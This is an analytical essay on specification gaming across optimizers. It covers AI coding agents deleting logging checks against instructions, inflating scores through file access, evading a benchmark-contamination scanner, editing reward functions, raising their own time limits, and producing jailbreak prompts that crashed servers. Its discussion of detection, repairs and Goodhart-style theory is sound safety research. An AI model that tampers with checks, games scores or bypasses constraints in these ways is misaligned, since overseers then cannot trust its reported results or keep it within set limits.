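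When scores are noisy, a search can favor designs that scored well partly by chance. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers believe that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", since a probe's result depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. On separate test data, the evolved designs improved less than their scores during the search had suggested.

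The researchers reduced the noise by training each design from several random starts. In the normal model, averaging four independent runs cuts the error variance to a quarter, so error makes up one fifth of the winner's expected gain instead of half.

Averaging doesn't remove the advantage from an exploit that works every time. Exploits also differ from normal errors in size, since most candidates gain nothing from them and a few gain an enormous amount. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 contains an exploit that gives it a perfect score, which no candidate can reach without an exploit, and these candidates are of average quality.

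| Candidates scored | Winner's expected quality without exploits | Chance that an exploit appears | Winner's expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

The million-candidate search almost certainly returns a winner no better than a random candidate. A designer who tested the set-up with 100 candidates would probably have seen no problem. The scarcity of human ratings gives some protection against rater exploitation for the same reason.

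An exploit also has to score higher than the honest candidates, so an optimizer is more likely to favor one when honest candidates score poorly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, contains nine ambiguous problems. In some of them the expected output is arbitrary, so an honest program has almost no chance of passing. Language models cheated much more often on the ambiguous problems than on the others.

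### How the optimizer proposes new candidates

Two optimizers with the same objective can find different exploits because they get information in different ways. Evolution strategies, the family of methods that found the Q*bert bug, learn only from the scores of noisy copies of a network. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) compares this process to simple hill-climbing and notes that it doesn't need backpropagation, the usual method of training a neural network.

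That difference allowed evolution strategies to exploit rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, a network made only of linear layers is no more powerful than a single layer, because multiplying by one set of weights and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that floating-point arithmetic makes the layers slightly nonlinear on a computer. Evolution strategies found weights that exploited this, and the networks could then solve non-trivial problems.

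To see how rounding can help, suppose a computer rounds any number within 10⁻³⁸ of zero to zero, which is roughly the limit for 32-bit numbers on some processors. One layer multiplies its input by 10⁻³⁸, and the next multiplies the result by 10³⁸. In exact arithmetic, the two layers cancel out. An input of 2 becomes 2 × 10⁻³⁸, which the computer can store, so it comes out as 2. But an input of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 10⁻³⁸, which the computer rounds to zero, so it comes out as 0. The network turns small inputs into zero and leaves large ones unchanged, which no linear function can do.

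Ordinary backpropagation misses this effect because it uses each layer's formula, which doesn't include rounding, to calculate how a small change would affect the output. For the input of 0.5, it multiplies the slopes of the two layers and gets 10⁻³⁸ × 10³⁸ = 1, although the real output stays at 0 when the input changes slightly. Evolution strategies only compare the scores of networks that have been run, and those scores include the effects of rounding.

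The researchers wanted this result, so it wasn't gaming, but the same weights would have been a simulator exploit in a project that needed a truly linear network.

Reinforcement learning usually combines both sources of information. It adjusts the policy network by backpropagation but learns about rewards by running the environment. It can therefore exploit errors in the simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did, but it treats the arithmetic inside its network as exact.

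The noise in evolution strategies also affects which solutions survive. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) found that simulated humanoids trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their network weights significantly better than those trained with a common form of reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies should therefore have trouble keeping an exploit that depends on exact weights. They can still keep one that depends on exact circumstances in the game, like the Q*bert bug, which the same network triggered in some games but not in others.

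Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that evolution strategies exploited the environment in some Atari games and did much better than standard reinforcement learning, but got stuck on poor solutions in others. This fits the idea that how an optimizer proposes solutions affects which ones it finds. Luck also mattered, since only one of three networks trained on Q*bert found the million-point bug.

Hybrid search helps separate the effects of proposal and selection, because it keeps evolutionary selection and changes only the proposer. A language model can propose simple exploits as well as sophisticated ones. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, found one that consisted of a few missing characters.

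A language model's KV cache stores data about every word fragment in the prompt, and when the prompt is long, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. Poudel and colleagues searched for policies that discard most of the cache without making the model's answers worse. Each policy scored the entries, moved the k best to the end of a list and returned the last k. In two of four runs, an edit removed the instruction to return only the last k, so the policy returned the whole list.

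In a test that called for discarding 88% of the cache, these two policies discarded nothing. They scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. After the researchers restored the missing characters, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. This was an objective loophole, because the model did answer that well with a full cache, but the scoring didn't measure how many entries remained.

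Each run had 500 rounds, and two of the four runs produced a program that had lost those characters. If every new program had the same chance p of losing them, p would be very roughly 1 in 700. A mid-sized language model wrote the edits without step-by-step reasoning. Nothing indicates that it was trying to cheat, and a program that deletes code at random could have made the same edit.

### What the proposer already knows about scoring

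A proposer that knows how the scoring works can target weaknesses in the scoring. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a hybrid search in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own code. One experiment was meant to stop the agent from hallucinating tool use, or writing as though it had run a tool when it hadn't. The software added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a tool's output.

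One version of the agent got a high score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Without markers to imitate, the model could still hallucinate without the check detecting it. This is measurement tampering, since putting the markers back would have removed the gain. Another version scored 1.67 without tampering, and its lineage began with improvements to the logging.

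The experimenters report that hacking was more frequent when they didn't hide the checking functions from the agent. The agent could edit its logging code in either case, so the difference probably came from knowledge of those functions rather than write access to the log. The evidence would be stronger with counts of hacking in each case, and with a version of the experiment in which the agent could read the functions but not edit them.

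*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with the same access. The task was to place 26 circles in a 1-by-1 square, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.634. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the scoring code, and a second agent reviewed the finished programs for hacks.

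The reviewer flagged between 8% and 17% of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger model, and none of about 376 by GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. If the weaker model's true rate were 0.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 376. The reviewer was also GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so it may have missed hacks that it was likely to write itself. But in runs without a reviewer, the stronger model's best scores exceeded ten billion, while the weaker model's stayed at about 2.636, so the choice of reviewer doesn't explain the whole difference.

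Ishibashi and colleagues also ran the stronger model in OpenEvolve, an open-source system in which the model returns code as text and has no access to the files. The model produced about 1,500 programs per run, and the best score was a modest 2.54. In this experiment, greatly inflated scores appeared only when the stronger model had file access. However, there were only two runs of each kind on a single task, and the systems differed in other ways, since the agents with file access could also run and debug their programs.

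### Which cases resemble classical evolution?

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer is one of the best-known cases of gaming in hybrid search, but too little is known about it to classify it confidently. In February 2025, the company announced that the system had made GPU programs 10 to 100 times faster. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the programs found that some avoided the correctness check.

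Sakana blamed this on "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana also said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had since made the evaluation more robust.

A memory exploit could work in at least two ways. If the evaluator computes the correct answer and then frees the memory, a program that requests memory for its own output may receive the same block with the answer still in it, and could pass without computing anything. That would be a simulator exploit in the broad sense, like the flawed GPU timer, because the program changed nothing. If the program instead overwrote memory that the check relied on, that would be measurement tampering.

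Kramár and colleagues describe another case, from early runs in which AlphaEvolve wrote prompts meant to get past a language model's safeguards. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the metric counted a missing response as a success. This was an objective loophole, since the record correctly showed no response. The researchers fixed it by counting missing responses as failures.

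One way to judge whether a case resembles classical evolution is to ask whether small random edits could have produced it.

| Case | Mechanism | Change to the candidate | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined list length | Measurement tampering | Several lines that work only together | Language-model gaming |
| Full KV cache | Objective loophole | A few missing characters | Classical evolution |
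| Under-reported memory | Measurement tampering | One number that no longer matched the code | Classical evolution |
| Prompts that crashed servers | Objective loophole | More text | Classical evolution |
| Removed log markers | Measurement tampering | Deleted code | Mixed |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Simulator exploit or measurement tampering | Unclear | Unclear |

The removed markers are a mixed case. Random deletion could have produced the edit, but the experimenters saw more hacking when the agent could read the checks. The edit's simplicity doesn't prove that the model had no strategy, because a person who wanted to keep the whole cache would have deleted the same few characters.

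### Knowledge of tests or access to them?

One view is that language models differ in kind from other optimizers because they can recognize tests and graders. A rival view is that the difference comes mostly from write access, since people now let language models edit files and use tools, which earlier optimizers could seldom do.

Several of the comparisons support the second view. GenProg deleted its target files through random edits, without any concept of a test. Claude Opus 4.5 has extensive knowledge of software, but its false memory reports disappeared when its code no longer touched the bookkeeping. GPT-5.2-Codex produced scores above ten billion in one system and nothing suspicious in another that kept it away from the files. The p for tampering stays at zero if no candidate can alter the measurement, regardless of the proposer's knowledge.

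But write access can't explain why two models with the same access behaved so differently on the circle task, or why hiding the checks from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent reduced hacking. Looking only at write access also makes the redefined list length seem easier to find than it is. Redefining the length takes a new class, a length method with the right name and a line that returns an object of that class. If random edits produced each piece once in 1,000 tries, all three would appear together about once in a billion tries. Selection couldn't accumulate the pieces one at a time, because an incomplete set gets no reward. A language model that has read a lot of Python can write all three in a single edit.

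Access to information can also lead an optimizer to a different way of gaming its objective when it can't edit the scorer. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each tried to improve a harness, the prompts, tools and control code through which another model works. They could read the scores and expected answers for the practice tasks but couldn't change the scoring code. The agents that ran the harnesses could search the web, so they might find published answers to the benchmark's questions. Using those answers would exploit an objective loophole, because the scorer would correctly mark them as right.

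Huang and colleagues therefore scanned whatever the agents retrieved for known benchmark material and scored any trial that used it as zero. In trials with one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, they found behaviour that evaded the scanner. Disguising retrieved text requires some idea of what the scanner looks for, but not access to its code.

Both views are partly right. Write access better explains whether tampering happens at all, while knowledge better explains how soon it happens and how elaborate it is. Knowledge also makes possible some exploits that random edits would almost never produce. For these exploits, the probability p might rise from one in a billion to one in a few hundred, so the claim of a difference in kind is reasonable. The claim is much weaker for slips like the missing characters in the cache policies.

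Training probably adds to the effect of knowledge, since models trained to reason on automatically checked problems gamed their objectives more often than their earlier versions. A direct test would run random edits and a language model on the same task, each with and without write access to the scoring code, and count the candidates needed to produce the first exploit. Ishibashi and colleagues come closest to this test, but both of their proposers were language models.

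### Catching exploits during a hybrid search

A hybrid search has to catch exploits while it runs, because a program with an inflated score becomes a parent and displaces legitimate programs. In a longer run of the cache experiment, the search had found a legitimate policy by round 1,073 that scored 90.7 and used the same three signals as the researchers' best policy. By round 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it at the top with a score of 95.6, and the search had not retained the legitimate policy.

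A comment in the program marked the edited section as off-limits, but the prompt didn't include this restriction and the software applied the edit anyway. Poudel and colleagues recommend stating such limits in the prompt and rejecting any edit that breaks them. They now check that each policy returns the right number of entries, all different and all within range. A policy that fails counts as invalid, so it can't earn a high score for accuracy.

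A known limit on the score can expose the crudest exploits. In the circle task, the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. This gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\le\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88,$$

so a score of ten billion needs no further investigation. A false score of 2.7 would pass this check, although it would attract attention by beating the best known result. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious for a similar reason, when a policy that should have discarded most of the cache did almost as well as no compression.

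A second language model can read the code to look for subtler hacks. Ishibashi and colleagues write that their reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but their table doesn't support this. When agents couldn't consult a database of earlier attempts, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the reviewer, after the researchers discarded scores above 3. When they could, the best score was slightly lower with the reviewer. Reviewing uses part of the budget, which may offset the benefit of keeping hacks out of the pool of parents.

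AlphaEvolve has a critique agent that checks an experiment for known weaknesses before the search starts. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it caught common problems but that new hacks still often emerged during the search. The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly examined the output, such as a set of points or a picture of it. They also ran short trial searches, fixed whatever had gone wrong and started again.

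Kramár and colleagues recommend a similar routine, but they also track measures that the search isn't optimizing and investigate when these lag behind the score. This can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of, unless the exploit also raises those measures.

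## Does any single mechanism recur under all three kinds of optimizer?

Evolution, reinforcement learning and language models have all gamed their objectives, but the evidence varies by mechanism. Each entry describes the clearest case and how it was discovered.

| Mechanism | Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Language models | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploit | Sims's twitching swimmers: spontaneous | Box surfing in hide-and-seek: spontaneous | GPU programs that hid work from the timer: spontaneous | Solar structures with levitating tiers: spontaneous |
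| Objective loophole | Krčah's falling pole creature: spontaneous | The circling boat in CoastRunners: spontaneous | Copying the reference GPU program: spontaneous | Cache policy that discarded nothing: spontaneous |
| Measurement tampering | GenProg's deleted answer files: spontaneous | The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack: spontaneous | Edits to a reward function: elicited | Removed log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine: spontaneous |
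| Rater exploitation | Not found | Robot hand in front of the camera: spontaneous | GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025: spontaneous | Comments that misled a labelling model in ACES: spontaneous |

Fourteen of the sixteen entries are spontaneous, partly because of how people collected them. Dharna and colleagues, for example, mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

Lehman and colleagues describe two projects in which people chose among evolved candidates, so the gap under evolution isn't due to a complete lack of human judges. In one, Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder, starting from one that looked like an alien face, when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car. In the other, a musician selected from short dance tracks that Peter Bentley's team had evolved to resemble hit records.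 The results surprised people in both projects, but nobody was misled about what they were choosing.

Measurement tampering is the only weak entry for language models. The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them, comes closest to a spontaneous case. Dharna and colleagues report that after one experiment exceeded its two-hour limit, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The edit falls just short of measurement tampering because it changed a constraint, not a score.

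FunSearch, a hybrid search system from Google DeepMind, provides a clearer example. It evolves programs that a language model writes to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found where the correct answer was in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. GenProg's program had also tampered with the answers used for comparison, by deleting them. Other FunSearch programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical vectors that triggered an edge case. These are closer to simulator exploits in the broad sense, so FunSearch probably produced at least two of the mechanisms.

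### How alike do the cases have to be?

Cases can share a mechanism in three senses, from weakest to strictest. In the first, the same link fails in the chain from candidate to score. In the second, an engineer could carry a specific repair over from one case to another and it would work. The repair has to be specific because "correcting the faulty link" would work every time by definition. In the third, the same process led each optimizer to the exploit.

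| Mechanism | Same link fails | Same repair works | Same process leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploit | Only on a broad definition | No | No |
| Objective loophole | Yes | Only within narrower types | Not shown |
| Measurement tampering | Yes, counting an elicited case | In most cases | No |
| Rater exploitation | Not under evolution | Partly, for the other two | Yes, for the other two |

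Simulator exploits meet the weakest standard only if the code that timed the GPU programs counts as part of a simulator. If the term covers only simulated worlds, the language-model entry should be "not found".

Objective loopholes meet the weakest standard without such stretching, since the world and the measurement worked as designed in all three cases. Measurement tampering also meets it, although the three candidate cases involve different changes. GenProg's program removed the data used for comparison, the NetHack agent changed the input to the success check, and Anthropic's model rewrote the scoring rule.

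Repairs transfer less well. A better integration method would have stopped Sims's swimmers but would not fix a timer that ignores extra streams of work. A check for physically impossible results might catch both, but it only detects the exploit. An energy check might still miss box surfing, which broke a different physical law because the surfers dragged a box along without pushing against the ground.

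Loopholes also differ in how they work. Potential-based shaping removes the reward for going in circles, as in the bicycle example, but Krčah's creature scored by falling once, so there was no loop for shaping to fix.

Measurement tampering meets this standard best. Taking away write access would have protected GenProg's answer files, the reward function that Anthropic's model edited, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's log markers. It would not have worked in NetHack, where an agent has to be able to eat, so the researchers had to change the success check instead.

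Better information helped against rater exploitation with the robot hand and with the reward model that had been judging arguments without the passage they were about. In ACES, however, the labelling model improved when it received less information.

The strictest standard is the hardest to apply because all optimizers, by definition, keep high scorers, but they propose candidates in different ways. GenProg makes random edits, for example, while Anthropic's model writes out plans.

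A shared process is still possible if exploits are usually easier to stumble on than intended solutions. Suppose that each new candidate has a chance $p_e$ of containing an exploit and a chance $p_h$ of being an honest solution. If the candidates are independent, the probability that the exploit appears first is

$$\frac{p_e}{p_e+p_h}.$$

If one in 1,000 candidates is an exploit and one in 100,000 is an honest solution, the search will find an exploit first about 99% of the time.

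An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici shows this kind of imbalance, although its result was legitimate. According to Lehman and colleagues, the pair evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, but many robots spun their way there. An extremely large part of the space of possible controllers produced spinning, while smooth steering required a delicate balance and took up only a tiny part.

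The same imbalance might explain why evolution found Krčah's tall creatures before good jumpers. But $p_e$ and $p_h$ depend on the proposer as well as the task, as with the Python list that returned a false length. To show that the same process leads to loopholes under all three optimizers, someone would have to measure both probabilities for each.

### Do loopholes recur by definition?

Objective loopholes are the strongest candidate for a mechanism that recurs under all three kinds of optimizer, but their recurrence may be nearly uninformative. Any objective that a person writes for a complicated task leaves something out. The definitions also count an undeserved gain as a loophole whenever the world and the measurement worked as designed and no rater was fooled. An optimizer that games its objective often enough is therefore bound to produce some loopholes.

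The best reply is that a definition settles what to call a gain but doesn't guarantee that the gain will occur, since an optimizer might always find the intended solution first. Asking whether a narrower type of loophole recurs also helps, because it could easily have been missing under one of the optimizers.

One such type is a score that depends on a single part of the whole. Krčah scored one block of each creature, the designers of the Lego task scored one face of the red block, and a rule in *Dr. Kernel* checked only for a marker in the code. All three cases were spontaneous, and checking the whole instead of the part would help in each.

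This type of loophole meets the second standard under all three optimizers, while the broader category doesn't. But it was picked out after the cases had been seen, and among dozens of cases some resemblance is likely to turn up by chance. A fair test would take new tasks, score only part of the task in half of them and the whole task in the other half, and check whether each optimizer games the partly scored tasks more.

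### Are the three optimizers independent?

Agreement between the reinforcement learning and language model columns is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods, because reinforcement learning played a part in all four language-model cases in the table. For example, it trained the models that wrote GPU programs, and the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' ratings. This overlap also explains why rater exploitation meets the strictest standard in both columns, since reinforcement learning raised a score derived from people's approval in the robot hand and GPT-4o cases.

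Some gaming by language models doesn't depend on this kind of training. The largest model in the experiment by Hu and colleagues already showed some reward hacking before any reinforcement learning, although some of the criteria were loose. In the cache experiment, an evolutionary search selected the policies that discarded nothing, and the scores never changed the language model's weights. But its developers may have trained it by reinforcement learning on other tasks.

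A stronger reply comes from CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image that falls outside all three groups. It learns by gradient descent from example images, with no population of candidates and no actions to reward. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Casey Chu and colleagues used it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The objective required the map to look like a real map and the reconstructed photograph to match the original.

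An ordinary map contains too little detail to reconstruct a photograph perfectly, so the network hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

This was an objective loophole, because the maps did look like maps and the photographs did match. Loopholes therefore occur under at least three methods that work differently: evolution, reinforcement learning and learning from examples. Language models are still not independent of reinforcement learning, but the claim that loopholes recur no longer depends on them.

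### Are human designers the common cause?

The recurrence might instead come from the people who write the objectives for every kind of optimizer. They have the same habits, such as scoring a convenient part of the task or using a game's points as the objective, and they reuse each other's environments. Very different optimizers could then encounter the same mistakes.

Much of this is true, but the designer's error only makes a gain possible, and the search still has to find the error. People played Q*bert for decades without reporting the bug that gave one evolved player nearly a million points. Geologists used Schoenauer's criterion without proposing chaotic piles of rock.

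Exploits can also occur when no person wrote the flawed rule. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that had to find food and avoid poison. Both were large red lights that the robots could tell apart only at close range. Each robot also had a blue light. Lehman and colleagues recount that some robots evolved a rule of treating blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to exploit that rule by showing blue near the poison.

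The researchers wanted to see how communication would evolve, so this wasn't specification gaming. It does show that selection can exploit a judge even when the designer hasn't been careless, and it's the closest example from evolution for the empty rater exploitation cell. However, the judges were other robots, not people or models standing in for them.

The best way to separate the designer's influence from the optimizer's is to give different optimizers the same flawed task. The experiment with simulated laws came close to doing this. On the real regulations, reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling and hybrid search each matched between half and two thirds of the withheld amendments. But a language model wrote the plans in every case, so the proposer stayed the same as well as the designer.

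### Walking without feet

The closest match between two optimizers is a way of walking. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep moving after it was damaged, so they first evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each type. They classified gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and counted the fastest gait of each type as the best.

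One cell in this archive was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this cell would be impossible to fill, but evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The test ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot had time to turn over.

Sumeet Batra and colleagues later saw something similar in a simulated humanoid. The simulation normally ends when the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height, because training after a fall is usually a waste of time. As they told Dharna and colleagues, they removed this rule to see what other gaits their algorithm would find. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground almost 0% of the time.

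Reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits, and Dharna and colleagues conclude from such matches that reward hacking isn't specific to any one optimization algorithm. They also take the matches as support for the view that creativity, and even mischief, is normal for AI agents.

But the second method isn't independent of evolution. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. It keeps an archive of policies sorted by foot contact, as Cully's team did. Starting from one policy with weights θ, a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates which changes to the weights would make the humanoid perform better ($\nabla f$), and which would increase the ground contact of its left foot ($\nabla m_1$) and right foot ($\nabla m_2$). The method then creates new policies by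 combining these changes in different proportions:

$$\theta_i=\theta+c_{i,0}\nabla f+c_{i,1}\nabla m_1+c_{i,2}\nabla m_2.$$

A negative $c_{i,1}$ produces a policy that uses its left foot less. An evolution strategy proposes sets of these three numbers, ranks the resulting policies by how much they improve the archive, and shifts its next proposals towards the numbers that worked best. Reinforcement learning then moves the starting policy in the most promising direction, and the cycle repeats.

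Reinforcement learning thus finds how to change the humanoid's behaviour, and evolution selects which changes to pursue. Dharna and colleagues describe the method as based on novelty search, which rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones. Batra and colleagues describe it as building on a later method that also rewards performance. Under either description, the method comes from evolutionary research, since Stanley conceived novelty search after an alien face he was evolving turned into a car.

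The two projects also asked almost the same question. Both sorted gaits by foot contact, so both looked for the best way to move with no foot contact, and any method that filled that cell had to find a gait that didn't use the feet. The match does show that the answer doesn't depend on random mutation or on having six legs, but it is weak evidence about whether two optimizers with different goals would find the same trick.

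It's also doubtful that this was gaming. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among valid solutions that exceeded expectations, not among misspecified fitness functions. Cully's team had asked for the fastest gait without foot contact and got one. Such a gait might help a robot whose feet no longer work. Batra's team removed the height rule to see what would happen. Dharna and colleagues call both gaits exploits, but it's hard to say which link failed in either case.

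A second match that they mention has a similar problem. They write that reinforcement learning produced exploits closely related to Sims's tall, falling creatures when David Ha let simulated walkers change the shape of their bodies. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, does call his method reinforcement learning, but it draws whole candidates from a normal distribution, including both the weights of the controller and the sizes of the legs. It scores 192 candidates per generation, running each one 16 times, and then shifts the average of every number $w_j$:

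$$\mu_j\leftarrow\mu_j+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(w^i)\,\frac{w^i_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Here $R(w^i)$ is the score of candidate i, and α sets the size of the step. If candidates with longer legs tend to score higher, the average leg gets longer. Evolution strategies work in much the same way. Ha points out that two well-known versions, like his own, closely follow the 1992 method.

A less striking pair of cases provides more independent evidence. In the video game NERO, players trained evolving robots and could put up walls for them to walk around. Lehman and colleagues recount that during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. In hide-and-seek, agents trained by reinforcement learning got past walls by surfing on boxes. The projects used different physics engines and unrelated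 algorithms, and both behaviours exploited their simulators. But the movements had little in common, so the match meets only the weakest standard.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Several theories offer a general explanation of gaming, which would give all four mechanisms a common cause. The best known is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

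In the regressional variant, a score is the true value plus some noise, so the highest scorer is partly lucky. In the extremal variant, the score tracks value among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. In the causal variant, the score and the value normally go together, but something raises the score without affecting the value. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the fact that someone is using the measure.

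A single variant can include cases from more than one of the four mechanisms. Krčah's motionless tower, GenProg's deleted files and the hallucinated Oracle all fit the causal variant, since each raised the score in a way that bypassed the goal. But the tower was a loophole and the other two were tampering, and they needed different repairs. The variants describe how a correlation breaks down, which helps predict trouble, but an engineer can't use them to identify which part to fix.

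The regressional variant comes closest to meeting all three standards. Any method that picks the best of many noisy scores will overestimate the winner, and the fix is always to measure it again. This problem affects best-of-n sampling from language models, and it affected Kramár and colleagues' search for probes with AlphaEvolve. For their humanoids and other simulated walkers, Batra and colleagues used an algorithm that averaged each policy's results over 10 simulations, and they later tested every policy in the archive another 50 times to get corrected scores. However, luck isn't one of the four mechanisms, and a lucky candidate hasn't exploited anything that would work again.

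### What the theorem on hackable rewards proves

Joar Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected reward under one function while lowering it under the other. If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, such a switch looks like progress but makes things worse. They proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically.

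A constant proxy gives every policy the same reward, so it can't mislead or guide an optimizer. The theorem therefore implies that any useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

A choice between three answers shows why. The proxy in this example puts the answers in the right order but overrates the best one.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
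| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1 |
| Always C | 2 | 3 |
| A 60% of the time, C 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.8, so the pair is hackable. The expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average,

$$J(p)=\sum_i p_i\,r_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer i and $r_i$ its reward. Two averages of this kind rank all mixtures the same way only if one set of rewards is a rescaled version of the other, with the same positive multiplier throughout and perhaps a constant added. Here the proxy overrates C relative to B, so some mixture has to come out in the wrong order.

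But an optimizer that maximizes this proxy will always choose C over the mixture, because C has the highest proxy reward, and C is also the best answer. The theorem shows that an exploit can exist, not that an optimizer will find it or choose it over an intended solution. That depends on factors the theorem leaves out, such as where the search starts and how it proposes candidates.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues blur this distinction by describing the definition as covering cases where optimizing the proxy strictly lowers true performance. In the example, the pair is hackable, but optimizing the proxy maximizes true performance.

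The theorem also needs the mixtures. If the only options were always A, always B and always C, the two rewards would rank them the same way and no exploit would exist. An evolutionary search often compares a limited number of fixed programs, so a guarantee about all stochastic policies doesn't directly apply to it. Some evolved candidates do behave randomly, though, such as Ofria's organisms, which randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their replication.

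Simulator exploits fall outside the theorem for another reason. The theorem compares two rewards in the same world, whereas Sims's swimmers had a reasonable reward in a world with the wrong physics. For the other three mechanisms, the theorem explains why a perfect proxy is so hard to write. But it would still be true if optimizers never found the exploits, so it can't show that a mechanism recurs.

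### The compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why optimizers find exploits. Human goals have many aspects, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses them into a simple score, so outputs as different as a valid proof and an invented argument might both get full marks. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards the evaluator's blind spots, because high scores are easier to get there. The model and its evaluator also adapt to each other in ways that can preserve these blind spots.

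The hypothesis is about large models, but its first two parts also fit some older cases. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. Dharna and colleagues recount that evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

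The fitness function sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the intended frequency. Over such a short time, a radio signal picked up from elsewhere could look as stable as the output of a real oscillator. No language model was involved, but the score discarded the difference between the two signals, as the hypothesis describes.

The third part, in which the evaluator also adapts, has a possible parallel in reinforcement learning. PAIRED is a training method in which one program creates challenges for two agents. The program earns more reward the further the first agent outscores the second, which is meant to make it create tasks that are difficult but possible. When Michael Dennis and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot, the program seemed to distinguish between the agents and applied much stronger forces to the second. The first agent also earned more from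 a wider gap, so it had no incentive to resist. The researchers never fully established how the program told the agents apart. GenProg's tests, by contrast, stayed the same while its programs evolved, so gaming doesn't require an evaluator that adapts.

The hypothesis works less well for simulator exploits and tampering, because it treats the evaluator as a fixed function that loses information about an output. Sims's fitness function could have recorded every detail of the swimmers' movements and still rewarded them, because the error was in the simulated water. In tampering, the candidate changes the evaluator. Wang and colleagues include test rewriting in their account as a way of bypassing the goal, but compression doesn't explain the gain in that case, since an answer file that contained every relevant detail would be just as easy to delete.

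ACES poses a different problem for the hypothesis that lost information causes gaming. If the hypothesis is right, giving an evaluator more to look at should usually help, but the labelling model did better once its developers hid the comments on each puzzle. A sensible reply is that the comments came from the candidate itself and were unreliable. But then the source of the evidence matters as well as its quantity, and the basic hypothesis covers only what the score leaves out.
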